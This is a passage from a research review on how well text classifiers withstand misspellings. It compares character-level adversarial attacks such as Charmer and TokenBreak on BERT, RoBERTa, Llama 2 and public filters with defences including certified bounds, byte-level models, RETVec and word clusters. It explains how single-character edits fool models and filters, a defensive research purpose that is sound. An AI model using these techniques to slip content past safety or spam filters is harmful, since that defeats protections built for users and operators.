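Llama 2 has more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT but was scarcely harder to fool. It dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about the much stronger language models now in use. They are also weak evidence about granularity, since all three models use subword tokens. Because nearly every attack succeeded, the number of edits distinguishes the models better than the success rate does. Attacks needed slightly more edits to fool RoBERTa than BERT on all three tasks, which could be due to RoBERTa's tokenizer, its longer pre-training or chance.

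Unknown tokens were almost irrelevant to the attacks' success. BERT's tokenizer produced none on the attacked texts in four of five datasets. On QNLI, 10.8% of attacked texts contained at least one, but the success rate stayed at 97.7% when the researchers excluded the characters responsible. BERT's errors came mainly from ordinary tokens in unusual combinations, so a lossless tokenizer would not remove this weakness.

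Charmer also exposed how much the word recognizer depends on the attacker's rules. Against BERT with a recognizer in front, it succeeded on 70.3% of texts while it left first and last letters alone, used only lowercase letters, skipped short words and edited each word at most once. Allowing edits to the first letter raised this to 98.6%. Without any of these rules, it was 100%. (The word clusters of Jones and colleagues went from 1% to 98% when the attacker could use characters other than lowercase letters.)

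Spaces were especially difficult to handle. When a space replaced the "a" in "charming", one defended system turned the resulting "ch rming" into "cold running". A recognizer that works word by word cannot rejoin the pieces.

Adversarial training worked much better for Abad Rocamora and colleagues than in the 2019 experiments. They ran the one-edit attack on BERT throughout training, so the misspellings were always chosen to fool the model as it was at that point. The success rate of a one-edit attack fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Accuracy under attack rose from about 33% to 69%. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so these results overstate the model's general robustness, and the trained model was no more robust to attacks that replace whole words.

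### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

An attack can prove that a classifier fails on a sentence, but it can prove that the classifier is safe only by trying every permitted version. Certified robustness uses a mathematical bound to prove that no permitted edit can change the label. The share of texts that are both correctly labelled and covered by such a proof is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

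Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this for convolutional networks that take single characters as input. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Swapping two different neighbouring letters counts as two edits.

For a text *S* with correct label *y*, let *g* be the score of *y* minus the score of another label *ŷ*. Let *G* be the most that a single edit can change this difference. The number of edits the classifier is certain to withstand is at least

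$$k^\star(S)=\min_{\hat y\neq y}\left\lfloor\frac{g_{y,\hat y}(S)}{G_{y,\hat y}}\right\rfloor$$

If the correct label leads by 2.6 and one edit can change the lead by at most 1, two edits cannot change the prediction. The researchers calculate *G*, the limit on how much one edit can change the lead, by multiplying together a bound for each layer, starting with the maximum distance between two character embeddings. During training, they divide each layer's output by its bound, which keeps *G* at or below 1.

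The table shows accuracy in per cent for the version of each classifier with the highest guaranteed accuracy at one edit.

| Dataset | No attack | One edit, Charmer | One edit, every version tried | One edit, guaranteed | Two edits, Charmer | Two edits, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 74.8 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
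| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

For single edits, Charmer came within 0.1 points of an exhaustive check, so the attack figures are close to the true robustness and the guarantees understate it. The exception is Fake-News, where the guarantee is nearly tight, but that test had only 50 texts. Longer texts were easier to protect, which the researchers think is because one character affects the meaning of a long text less.

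The guarantees came with a large drop in accuracy. With ordinary training, the same kind of network scored between 86% and 89% on held-out film reviews, but the method could guarantee none of its answers. The constrained versions scored between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always choosing the more common label.

These guarantees do not extend to BERT or any other model with a subword tokenizer. A bound for such a model would need to limit how much one character can change the tokens and how much that change in the tokens can change the output. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer as one obstacle. Another is that standard Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, have no finite bound of this kind.

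A different method, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), avoids the tokenizer by counting edits in tokens. It randomly deletes tokens from a text many times, classifies each shortened version and takes the most common label. If the winning label's margin is large enough, changing a few tokens cannot overturn the result, because the original and altered texts share many of their shortened versions. This guarantee holds only with high probability. Its contribution is to vary the deletion rate with the length of the text, since long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and remain classifiable.

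How many typos a guarantee for a fixed number of token edits covers depends on the tokenizer's granularity. If "inspire" is one token but "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", one wrong letter causes three token edits, a replacement and two insertions, and a guarantee for two edits would not cover it. With character tokens, one replaced letter is always one edit. With whole-word tokens and an unknown token, any number of wrong letters within a single word is also one edit, as long as no typo adds or removes a space.

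The size of the protected region can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues report that their method increases the median number of protected token sequences by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, a single replacement has about six million possible outcomes, so 30 orders of magnitude could correspond to only about five more edits. A larger vocabulary would increase the number of protected sequences without protecting the text from any more typos.

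### Token size or something else?

In two studies, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran essentially the same one-edit Charmer attack against three classifiers on SST-2. BERT's accuracies under attack are calculated from the attack's success rates.

| Classifier | Input | No attack | After one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | word pieces | 92.4% | 33% |
| BERT, adversarial training | word pieces | 87.2% | 69% |
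| Convolutional network with bounded layers | characters | 69.7% | 45% |

Neither the table nor the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues settle whether characters are more robust than word pieces, because the networks and their training changed along with the input. The first and last rows suggest that characters are more robust, but in those experiments a character network did worse than BERT under attack. The first two rows share a tokenizer and a network design, yet their accuracy under attack differs by 36 points. That is larger than any gap between input units after a single edit in the 2019 experiments, so a difference in training could easily hide an effect of token size or be mistaken for one.

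*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) tested nine public filters. Those with Unigram tokenizers withstood the attack, while many with WordPiece tokenizers failed, but the same difficulty applies because the model family changed with the tokenizer.

Attacks can still test granularity if the rest of the experiment stays fixed. An experimenter would pre-train one network several times with different vocabularies, fine-tune each version in the same way and attack them all under one rule that counts edits in characters. Each version would need its own search for damaging misspellings, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that misspellings chosen against one model succeeded considerably less often on another. Reusing one set of attacked sentences would therefore favour every version except the one they were chosen against. With one edit per sentence, the search could try every possible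 edit, so no vocabulary would look safer only because its weak points are harder to find.

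## Classifiers that replace or supplement the fixed vocabulary

If a fixed vocabulary makes classifiers vulnerable to misspellings, an otherwise identical classifier without one should lose less accuracy on misspelled text. Researchers have built many classifiers without a fixed vocabulary, but most also changed the network or its training data. The more controlled comparisons suggest that the vocabulary is only part of the problem.

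### Bytes in place of tokens

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) switched mT5, a multilingual Google model with a SentencePiece vocabulary, to bytes. They tried to change as little else as possible but still had to make substantial changes. In the second-smallest version of mT5, the vocabulary took up 66% of the 582 million parameters. Bytes need almost none of these, so the researchers moved them into the network's layers. They also made the encoder three times as deep as the decoder. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, but an mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average and a ByT5 token is a single byte, so ByT5 saw only about a quarter as much text.

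These are the average scores on GLUE, a collection of English tests that consists mostly of classification tasks.

| Parameters | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| 582 million | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| 1.23 billion | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| 3.74 billion | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| 12.9 billion | 90.7 | 90.1 |

At the larger sizes, byte-level models lose less than one point on clean text. Xue and colleagues attribute the small byte-level models' lead to their decision to move parameters. They also report that byte-level models are significantly more robust to noise, but the same change deepened the encoder, which could account for some of that robustness.

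A later paper, *MANTa* (2022), found no such advantage on unfamiliar noise. It introduces a model that reads bytes and learns to group them, and compares it with ByT5 and the subword model T5. The test randomly altered 5%, 10% or 15% of the byte positions. The models performed similarly when only the test data was noisy. When the fine-tuning data was noisy too, both byte-based models coped with every noise level, while T5 quickly got worse. This suggests that reading bytes makes it easier for a model to learn to handle misspellings, but does not protect a model that was never trained on them.

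The main drawback of bytes is that they make sequences longer. A standard Transformer compares every position with every other, so a sequence four times as long needs 16 times as many comparisons. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which converts a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes, reports that outputs contain two to four times as many units. The byte model scored 64.0% on a set of Chinese character tasks, against 54.4% for the token model. When both models could reason before answering, the scores were closer, at 89.1% and 87.8%. These tasks include counting and reversing characters, which are different skills from classifying text that contains typos.

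### Models that learn to group bytes

Newer byte-level models shorten the sequence themselves. H-Net, the model from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns during training where to place boundaries between groups of bytes.

The paper tests robustness on HellaSwag, where a model picks the right continuation of a short text from four options. A program added spaces, deleted characters, repeated characters, capitalized random letters or capitalized everything. The models trained only on clean text, with equal data and computation. All the byte-level models were more robust than the token-based one, and a version of H-Net with two stages of grouping had the highest average.

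Scores differed greatly between types of noise, which the averages don't show. SpaceByte++, a byte-level model, scored 54.0% on text in capitals but only 29.3% to 35.8% on the other four types, where guessing would score 25%. The capitals score raised its average to 36.2%.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) also reports a particularly large advantage on text in capitals for its model, which processes text as both bytes and words. When the question was in capitals, a token-based model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-and-word model. This comparison uses only tasks on which the two models had similar scores before the change. The byte-and-word model was also more robust when a program shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word.

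Byte models probably handle capitals well because they need to learn only 26 pairs of letters, whereas a token-based model has to learn separately for each word that forms like "FREE" and "free" are related. But a developer can get the same protection with any tokenizer by lowercasing the text first, if capitals don't matter for the label.

Two 2026 papers used the same five types of noise. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) refines H-Net and again finds that noise reduces the performance of a token-based model, Llama 3.2, much more than that of the byte-level models. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), the new model averages 29.00% over clean and altered text, compared with 27.73% for a Transformer. Both scores are so close to chance that the difference is weak evidence about robustness.

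The largest gap is in Persian, where *H-Net++* (2025) reports 69.4% accuracy under spelling noise for its model, against 45.3% for a GPT-2 model trained on Persian. The paper attributes the gap to the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character inside many Persian words. When its use differs from the training text, a fixed vocabulary splits the words in unfamiliar ways. But H-Net++ also scored 5.4 points higher on a general Persian benchmark, so part of its lead may come from being a better model overall.

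A more radical option is to avoid character codes. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a model that reads text as images. On SST-2 film reviews, its accuracy fell by 0.3 as noise increased, while an ordinary language model's fell by 0.6. If accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model ended at 0.4 or below, which is worse than guessing between two labels. It may have stopped giving usable answers, which could not happen with a conventional classifier that has an output for each label.

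### Words built from their letters

Another approach keeps whole words as units but computes each word's representation from its characters. The sequence stays short, and the model needs no list of known words.

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) replaces BERT's embedding table with a small convolutional network. The network turns each character into 16 numbers, applies filters that span one to seven characters, and converts their strongest responses into the 768 numbers that BERT expects. A typo affects only the filter positions that overlap it, so a large part of the word's representation can stay unchanged.

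El Boukkouri and colleagues trained CharacterBERT and a matching BERT on the same text, which makes their comparison better controlled than ByT5's. They found no general loss of accuracy on medical text. CharacterBERT scored about 1.5 to 2 points higher than BERT on two tasks that involve relations between chemicals or drugs, but lower on a small sentence-similarity test. Pre-training took 55 hours instead of 26.5, mainly because CharacterBERT could not share its embedding table with its output layer. Once trained, it was slightly faster than BERT. The researchers claim only "signs of improved robustness" to noise.

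Projection models use a fixed calculation instead of a learned network. Sankar, Ravi and Kozareva (2019), in *On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections*, break the text into short character or word sequences and hash these into 1,120 bits. The method is designed to give similar inputs similar bits. Each bit switches one learned vector on or off, and the sum of the active vectors represents the text. Phones can store such a model easily because the number of vectors does not grow with the number of words.

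The table gives accuracy in per cent when a program randomly drops, inserts or swaps characters in a given share of words. ATIS contains requests about flights, and MRDA contains utterances from meetings.

| Dataset | Input | No errors | 20% of words | 40% of words | 60% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | word pieces | 91.7 | 80.4 | 71.6 | 61.1 |
| ATIS | words | 92.0 | 83.6 | 75.8 | 66.6 |
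| ATIS | projections | 93.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.4 |
| MRDA | word pieces | 79.2 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 67.6 |
| MRDA | words | 78.1 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 55.5 |
| MRDA | projections | 87.2 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 84.2 |

Token size had no consistent effect here. The word model did better than the word-piece model on ATIS, but much worse on MRDA at the higher error rates. The projection model was far more robust than either, but it also used a different network. It turned the whole text into a single set of bits, while the other two were recurrent networks that read tokens in order.

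A second projection model, ProSeqo, is easier to compare with the ordinary recurrent networks because it is also recurrent. With errors in 20% of words, it lost an average of 3.0 points over four datasets, while the ordinary recurrent networks lost about 12.4 with either words or word pieces and BERT lost 11.4. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. At the same error rate on ATIS, the word-piece network lost 20.1 points in this comparison but 11.3 in the table above. Sankar and colleagues tested only random errors, not attacks.

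### The same tokenizer with and without a vocabulary

Islam, Aguilar and colleagues (2022) tested the fixed vocabulary most directly, in *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning*. They trained a small recurrent network to predict whether each character starts a new token. It learned from the splits of a Unigram tokenizer, excluding words that Unigram had broken into too many single letters. A token's representation combines the network's output for its characters, so any string can be a token.

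They then made a second version that splits text the same way but looks up each token in a fixed list of 69,480 tokens. On English inference, a task with three labels, the version without a list scored 60.6% and the version with one scored 59.9%. Standard Unigram tokenizers scored 58.0% and 58.7%.

The researchers next added typos to up to 70% of the words. All the models got worse, but the version without a fixed vocabulary remained the most accurate. The version with a fixed vocabulary lost accuracy because it replaced every token missing from that vocabulary with the unknown token.

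This result does not favour small tokens. Unigram splits "timlline" into "t", "i", "m", "l" and "line", while the new tokenizer keeps it as one token. A large token is harmful here only if the model has to look it up. If the model can compute a representation from the letters, the representation of the whole token "timlline" can still resemble that of "timeline".

The experiment also gives only limited evidence about fixed vocabularies in general. The version with a list lacked the fallback to smaller tokens that BPE and Unigram normally have. Removing the list also let the tokenizer keep learning during training on the task, so the two versions differed in more than the lookup. The paper calls the noise adversarial, but it describes typos in a set share of words, not a search for changes that fool the classifier.

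### Swapping the input layer under attack

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers against attacks, keeping the classifier's design the same while changing how its input was encoded. RETVec encodes each of a word's first 16 characters as 24 bits. A small network with 230,000 parameters then compresses these 384 bits into 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, adding artificial typos to many of the words, so that different versions of a word would get similar numbers.

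For each type of input, they trained a small BERT from scratch on news topics. They then ran three character-level attacks, including the one by Pruthi and colleagues, on 1,000 texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average over the attacks in the last column. fastText builds word vectors from short letter sequences.

| Input | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, vocabulary of 32,000 | 89.4 | 32.3 |
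| SentencePiece, vocabulary of 32,000 | 89.8 | 25.8 |
| BPE, vocabulary of 32,000 | 90.8 | 29.2 |
| fastText | 92.6 | 40.5 |
| RETVec's character bits only | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| Full RETVec | 93.7 | 51.7 |

Whole-word tokenization was slightly more robust to the attacks than subword tokenization. The unknown token may explain the difference, since a simple word list replaces most misspellings with this same placeholder.

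The fifth row is harder to reconcile with the counting argument. The character bits give a different code to every word of up to 16 characters, so an attacker keeps nearly all the options that a lossless tokenizer would allow. Yet accuracy under attack was 18 points higher than with whole words. The character bits seem to help because a small edit can leave most of the code unchanged. Insertions and deletions, which shift all the following letters by one place, were the typos they handled worst.

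The typo training added only about one point under attack but improved robustness to random typos by up to 15%. Without it, the character bits had no clear advantage over subwords until about 60% of the words contained random typos. Both versions of RETVec did clearly better only when common human misspellings affected more than 30% of words. Bursztein and colleagues cite typo rates of 16% to 19% for search queries, so a typical user might notice little difference.

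RETVec loses little accuracy on clean text. It averaged 88.0% across four datasets and three network designs, compared with 87.1% for whole words and 85.8% for SentencePiece. A full-size BERT pre-trained with RETVec scored 79.1 on GLUE, against 79.6 with SentencePiece, and took about 10% less time to pre-train. Converting a large set of reviews without a graphics processor took 570 seconds instead of 877, but only because RETVec spread the work over many processor cores, using more than four times as much processor time in total.

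### A new front end for an existing BERT

In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) trained a character-level recurrent network to reproduce the output of BERT's tokenizer and embedding table. During training, the network takes a misspelled sentence as input and learns to produce the embeddings of the correctly spelled one. The fine-tuned classifier then receives these embeddings in place of its usual input, with no change to the classifier itself.

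Their attack ranks words by how strongly they indicate one label. It then makes one edit to each of up to ten words, trying up to four possible edits per word. One version can also add or remove spaces. The next table compares MockingBERT with the word clusters of Jones and colleagues. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean text, under attack without changes to spaces, and under attack with them.

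| System | IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0; 60.6; 58.6 | 91.4; 42.2; 38.8 | 95.2; 71.2; 70.4 |
| BERT with word clusters | 78.6; 72.0; 53.8 | 75.8; 72.6; 33.8 | 90.4; 86.4; 71.0 |
| BERT with MockingBERT | 86.8; 70.6; 69.0 | 86.2; 57.0; 56.8 | 95.2; 88.6; 89.8 |

MockingBERT loses much less clean accuracy than the clusters and also handles attacks that change spaces, which the clusters were not designed for. The clusters do better on the short SST-2 reviews when the attacker doesn't change spaces. Each test used only 500 texts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

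In an additional experiment on IMDb, reading characters did not improve robustness without training on misspellings. When Jezabek and Singh trained the new front end only on correctly spelled text, its accuracy under attack was 56.4%, lower than ordinary BERT's 60.6%. Training on misspellings raised the new front end's accuracy to 70.6%, or to 74.4% when that training did not alter spaces.

Fine-tuning BERT on misspellings with its original tokenizer lowered its accuracy under attack to 53.6%. In *CharBERT* (2020), adversarial training improved a BERT model's performance on misspelled text, but only moderately. In the IMDb experiment, removing the fixed vocabulary and training on typos worked only in combination. This resembles the T5 result in *MANTa*, where byte-level models benefited more from training on noise.

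RETVec's character bits, by contrast, helped under attack without any training on typos. One difference is that RETVec's classifier learned directly from those bits. MockingBERT's front end is trained to copy BERT's tokenizer, so if its training data contains no typos, nothing teaches it to handle them differently from BERT.

### One code for a word and its misspellings

Jones and colleagues designed the word clusters to discard the spelling differences that character models keep, while balancing stability against fidelity. They built the clusters from 100,000 frequent words and represented each cluster by its most frequent member, so BERT can process the result as ordinary words with its usual tokenizer. Strings that match no cluster become a mask symbol.

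The misspellings of a sentence usually produce only a few code sequences, so the researchers could run the classifier on all of them and calculate robust accuracy exactly. They counted the attack as successful for the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 possible sequences. The figures for the other systems come from a search for successful attacks, so their true robust accuracy may be lower. All results are averages over six GLUE tasks.

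| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one edit per word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT fine-tuned on random misspellings | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| BERT with a word recognizer | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with word clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

With the clusters, the attack lowers accuracy by only 4.8 points, but the clusters themselves lower accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points. This reduction ranges from 3.9 points on a paraphrase test to 15.5 on MNLI, an inference test in which small differences between words matter more. On RTE, a smaller inference test with two labels, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about what a classifier could get by always giving the same answer.

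Jones and colleagues also built clusters to prioritize stability, placing any two words that share a typo in the same cluster. These did worse on both clean accuracy (72.7%) and robust accuracy (70.0%). Merging too many words removes so much information that even robust accuracy falls.

These results are strong evidence that the fixed vocabulary is not solely to blame for errors on misspelled input. The clusters depend on a fixed list of words, and the classifier is still BERT with its WordPiece tokenizer. Accuracy under the permitted attacks rose from below 7% to above 71% because the misspellings no longer reached the tokenizer as different strings. However, the protection depends on which attacks the rules permit, as the attacks with spaces in the MockingBERT experiments show.

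### Removing leftover tokens

A much smaller change is to delete troublesome tokens from an existing vocabulary. BPE builds long tokens in steps and keeps the intermediate pieces. For example, it uses "includ" to build "include" and "including", but "includ" rarely occurs on its own afterwards. The model then has few chances to learn what it means, and a typo can cause the tokenizer to produce it.

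Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, find these leftovers by counting. For each token, let *F*₁ be how often it appears in the final tokenized text and *F*₂ how often it disappears into a longer token. A low value of

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

marks a possible leftover. To avoid deleting useful pieces such as "re", the method also requires that the token has predictable neighbours on at least one side. It then splits each leftover into smaller tokens and merges these again where the remaining vocabulary allows. "Cor" and "ruptions" become "corruption" and "s". Between 4% and 10% of the English tokens in six common tokenizers qualified for removal.

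The robustness test used 10,000 questions with one edit each, such as changing "assembly" to "asssembly", which the original tokenizer splits into "ass" and "sembly". Two Qwen models answered the questions without retraining. The scores measure the overlap between each model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | Tokenizer | Score with edit | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | original | 79.66 | 1.78% |
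| Qwen-3-8B | LiteToken | 80.16 | 0.82% |
| Qwen-3-32B | original | 83.12 | 0.98% |
| Qwen-3-32B | LiteToken | 83.30 | 0.29% |

LiteToken's benefit is smaller than the reduced drops suggest. On the edited questions, it raised the smaller model's score by only 0.50 points and the larger model's by 0.18. If the drops are in points, the models scored about 81.4 and 84.1 on the unedited questions with the original tokenizer, and about 81.0 and 83.6 with LiteToken. So roughly half of the reduction in the drop for the smaller model, and most of it for the larger one, comes from LiteToken's lower scores on the unedited questions.

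The test also favours the method because every edit was chosen to produce one of the tokens that LiteToken removes, which most ordinary typos would not do. The task was also question answering rather than classification. The result supports the narrow claim that rarely used tokens cause some of the damage from typos, but the damage was under two points even on a test designed to expose these tokens.

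### RETVec in a spam filter

Spammers can misspell words to evade filters, so spam filtering is a natural use for a robust input layer. Bursztein and colleagues at Google retrained a version of a model from the company's email spam filter, replacing SentencePiece with RETVec. They tested it on internal messages, with the threshold set to mark 0.80% of legitimate mail as spam.

The share of spam caught rose by 0.51%, and the new model found 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. These figures imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. The new model also responded 30% faster. These results come from a test set, so they do not measure how much spam reached users before or after any change to the live filter.

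A test like this isolates the effect of the tokenizer better than a before-and-after comparison of a live service. Spammers change their methods when a filter improves, the mix of incoming mail shifts, and engineers update other parts of the system. Any of these changes could reduce the amount of missed spam, and missed spam could rise even though the filter had improved if attackers had become more active.

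Even the internal test changed several things at once. RETVec splits text into words instead of subwords, computes their representations from characters, and was trained on typos. The paper does not report results separately for misspelled and correctly spelled spam, so some of the gain may be unrelated to altered words. Google could check this by comparing the two models on each group of messages and adding a third model that uses only the character bits.

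## Whether robustness to ordinary noise carries over to attacks

A developer who has made a classifier cope with typing errors or dialect spelling can reasonably hope that it will also withstand deliberate misspellings. Typing errors and deliberate misspellings both break a familiar word into pieces that rarely occurred together in training. If the network has learned to recognize words from such pieces, it should do so whether or not the misspelling was deliberate.

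Robustness to ordinary noise may not carry over to attacks, because ordinary variants recur. People in Zurich often write "nöd", and thousands of people type "teh", so the same spellings will appear both in a classifier's training text and when it is used. An attacker, however, can search for a spelling that the classifier never learned to handle.

Suppose a classifier mislabels a review for 12 of the 389 misspellings of "miserable" that Jones and colleagues allow, and training on noisy text reduces this to four. Accuracy over all the misspellings rises from about 97% to 99%. An attacker who can try every misspelling still succeeds, because a single misspelling that causes an error is enough. Robust accuracy rises only if training eliminates all such misspellings for some texts.

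In the attack experiments, training on misspellings did little to protect BERT or RETVec but clearly helped MockingBERT's character-level front end. The front end was trained with the correct word for each misspelling, whereas ordinary fine-tuning provides only a label for the whole text. That may be why ordinary fine-tuning carries over less well to attacks, although the front end also reads characters, unlike BERT.

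### From one kind of accidental error to another

Even among accidental errors, robustness to one kind does not always carry over to another. The clearest tests come from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. They then replaced every word in the test text for which they had an error, or 40% to 51% of words. For comparison, they generated artificial errors, such as replacing one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

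One of their models represents a word by the average of its letters' embeddings, so scrambling the letters doesn't change the representation. The table shows the model's BLEU scores for translating French into English after training on different kinds of text. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the overlap between the output and a human translation.

| Training text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Real errors |
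|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| With keyboard typos | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| With real errors | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| With both | 31.3 | 26.9 | 24.2 |

Training on keyboard typos raised the score on keyboard typos by 25 points, but raised the score on real errors by less than one. The gains from training on real errors were almost as specific to that type of noise. The German and Czech results are harder to use because some training runs seem to have failed. For example, the German model trained on keyboard typos scored 10.0 on scrambled text, compared with 27.5 for the model trained on clean text.

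The type of error also affected which token size looked better. Belinkov and Bisk tested a BPE system and a fully character-level system, both trained on clean Czech. The character system scored higher with keyboard typos (2.9 against 1.4), but the BPE system scored slightly higher with real errors (11.9 against 11.4). The BPE system also scored about four points higher on clean text, and the two systems differed in design, so this is weak evidence about granularity.

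*Training on Synthetic Noise* found more carry-over in a translation model that builds each word's representation from its characters. The researchers left 60% of training words unchanged and gave each of the rest a random deletion, insertion, replacement or swap. Real errors lowered the German-to-English score from 34.2 to 12.5 for a model trained on clean text. The model trained on random noise scored 23.3 on the same text, recovering half of the loss. The recovery was 28% for French and 21% for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

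The results depended heavily on the mixture of errors used in training. Training on deletions alone gave a German score of 17.4, compared with 15.0 for all the other error types together. The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions keep the network from relying on fixed distances between letters. Earlier work trained only on replacements and swaps, so it missed this benefit.

The same training had no clear effect on the translation of Reddit posts. The French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1, while the English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Reddit users write "catho" for "catholique", which is five deletions in one word, and they use new words and emoticons that no random typo would produce. Training on typing errors is therefore a poor substitute for training on a community's own spelling habits. These translation tests involved no attacker, but they show that the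 training errors may have to match the test errors closely.

### Separating a word from its ending

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) reported results for one tokenization method on both non-standard writing and attacks in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*. They designed the method for inflections, the changes of form that mark grammar, as in "take", "takes" and "took". Speakers of Colloquial Singapore English, African American Vernacular English and English as a second language often use inflections differently from standard English, and might write "she take the bus yesterday".

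BERT's tokenizer represents "take" and "took" as unrelated tokens. Base-inflection encoding replaces "took" with "take" and a symbol for the past tense, so a sentence contains the token "take" whichever form it uses. A tagger first labels each word's part of speech. A program then uses a dictionary and rules to find the base forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and WordPiece splits the result as usual. The encoding discards very little information, because a program can usually reconstruct the original sentence from the base forms and symbols.

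Tan and colleagues attacked each model separately with Morpheus, which changes inflections to make a model fail. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the MNLI inference test. The last two columns cover text from domains absent from the training data.

| Encoding and training | Familiar domains, clean | Familiar domains, attacked | New domains, clean | New domains, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
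| WordPiece | 83.4 | 58.7 | 83.6 | 59.8 |
| Base-inflection | 83.0 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 76.6 |
| Base-inflection, same symbol for all inflections | 82.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| WordPiece, trained on attacks | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 75.8 |
| Base-inflection, extra training on clean text | 82.2 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 81.0 |

The encoding cut the loss on familiar domains from 24.7 points to 6.9 without any attacked text in training. Using the same symbol for every inflection cut it further, to 2.1 points, because this removed most of the information that the attacker was changing. In translation, where tense and number matter more, the single symbol lowered the score on clean text from 29.6 to 28.1 and raised it under attack from 17.8 to 20.9. Jones and colleagues faced the same trade-off between stability and fidelity with their word clusters.

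Training on attacks worked very well on familiar domains and less well on new ones. The result on familiar domains looks odd, though, because accuracy before rounding was 0.01 points higher under attack than on clean text. An attack that searches for the worst version of each text should not normally raise accuracy.

Tan and colleagues could not find suitable labelled datasets for dialects, so they measured how well BERT predicts hidden words in interviews with African Americans and in posts from a Singaporean forum. Their measure, pseudo-perplexity, is lower when the model gives the correct words higher probabilities. After further training on standard English only, the model with base-inflection encoding had 50% to 65% of the ordinary model's pseudo-perplexity on the dialect texts.

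Part of this gain could come from the added grammar symbols, if they are easier to predict than words. They cannot easily explain all of it, because the encoding did slightly worse than WordPiece on standard English. The study shows a gain on both kinds of input, but it measures different things on each, and better prediction of hidden words does not guarantee better classification.

The attack was also unusually narrow. "Take" has only four other forms for an attacker to try, and the encoding maps all of them to the same base. It does not do this for the many misspellings of a word like "miserable". Tan and colleagues note that misspellings can also cause the tagger to mislabel a word, in which case the program may not find its base form. The result supports carry-over where the possible variants are few and the tokenizer handles them all in the same way, but it provides little evidence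 about attackers who can misspell words freely.

In their only comparison across vocabulary sizes, Tan and colleagues measured how similar the token sequences of original and attacked sentences were under WordPiece, BPE and Unigram. Similarity fell as vocabularies grew, since larger vocabularies produce shorter sequences, in which one changed token is a larger share. They did not train classifiers at these sizes, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Base-inflection encoding increased similarity by only 1% to 2.5%, compared with a gain of 17 points under attack. The few tokens it preserves may be the ones that matter most, but overlap alone would not have predicted that gain.

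### Training on several splits of the same word

Another approach keeps the vocabulary and varies how the tokenizer splits the training text. BPE-dropout (2020) skips merges at random. With the three merges from the earlier example, the network would sometimes receive "free" as one token, sometimes as "fr" and "ee", and sometimes as four letters. WordPiece applies no merges, so its counterpart, MaxMatch-Dropout (2022), randomly ignores vocabulary entries while searching for the longest match.

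Random splitting gives the network practice with small pieces of correctly spelled words. Typos often break words into similarly small pieces, so this practice might help with them too. But the pieces of a misspelled word don't join to form the original word, and random splitting never gives the network examples of this.

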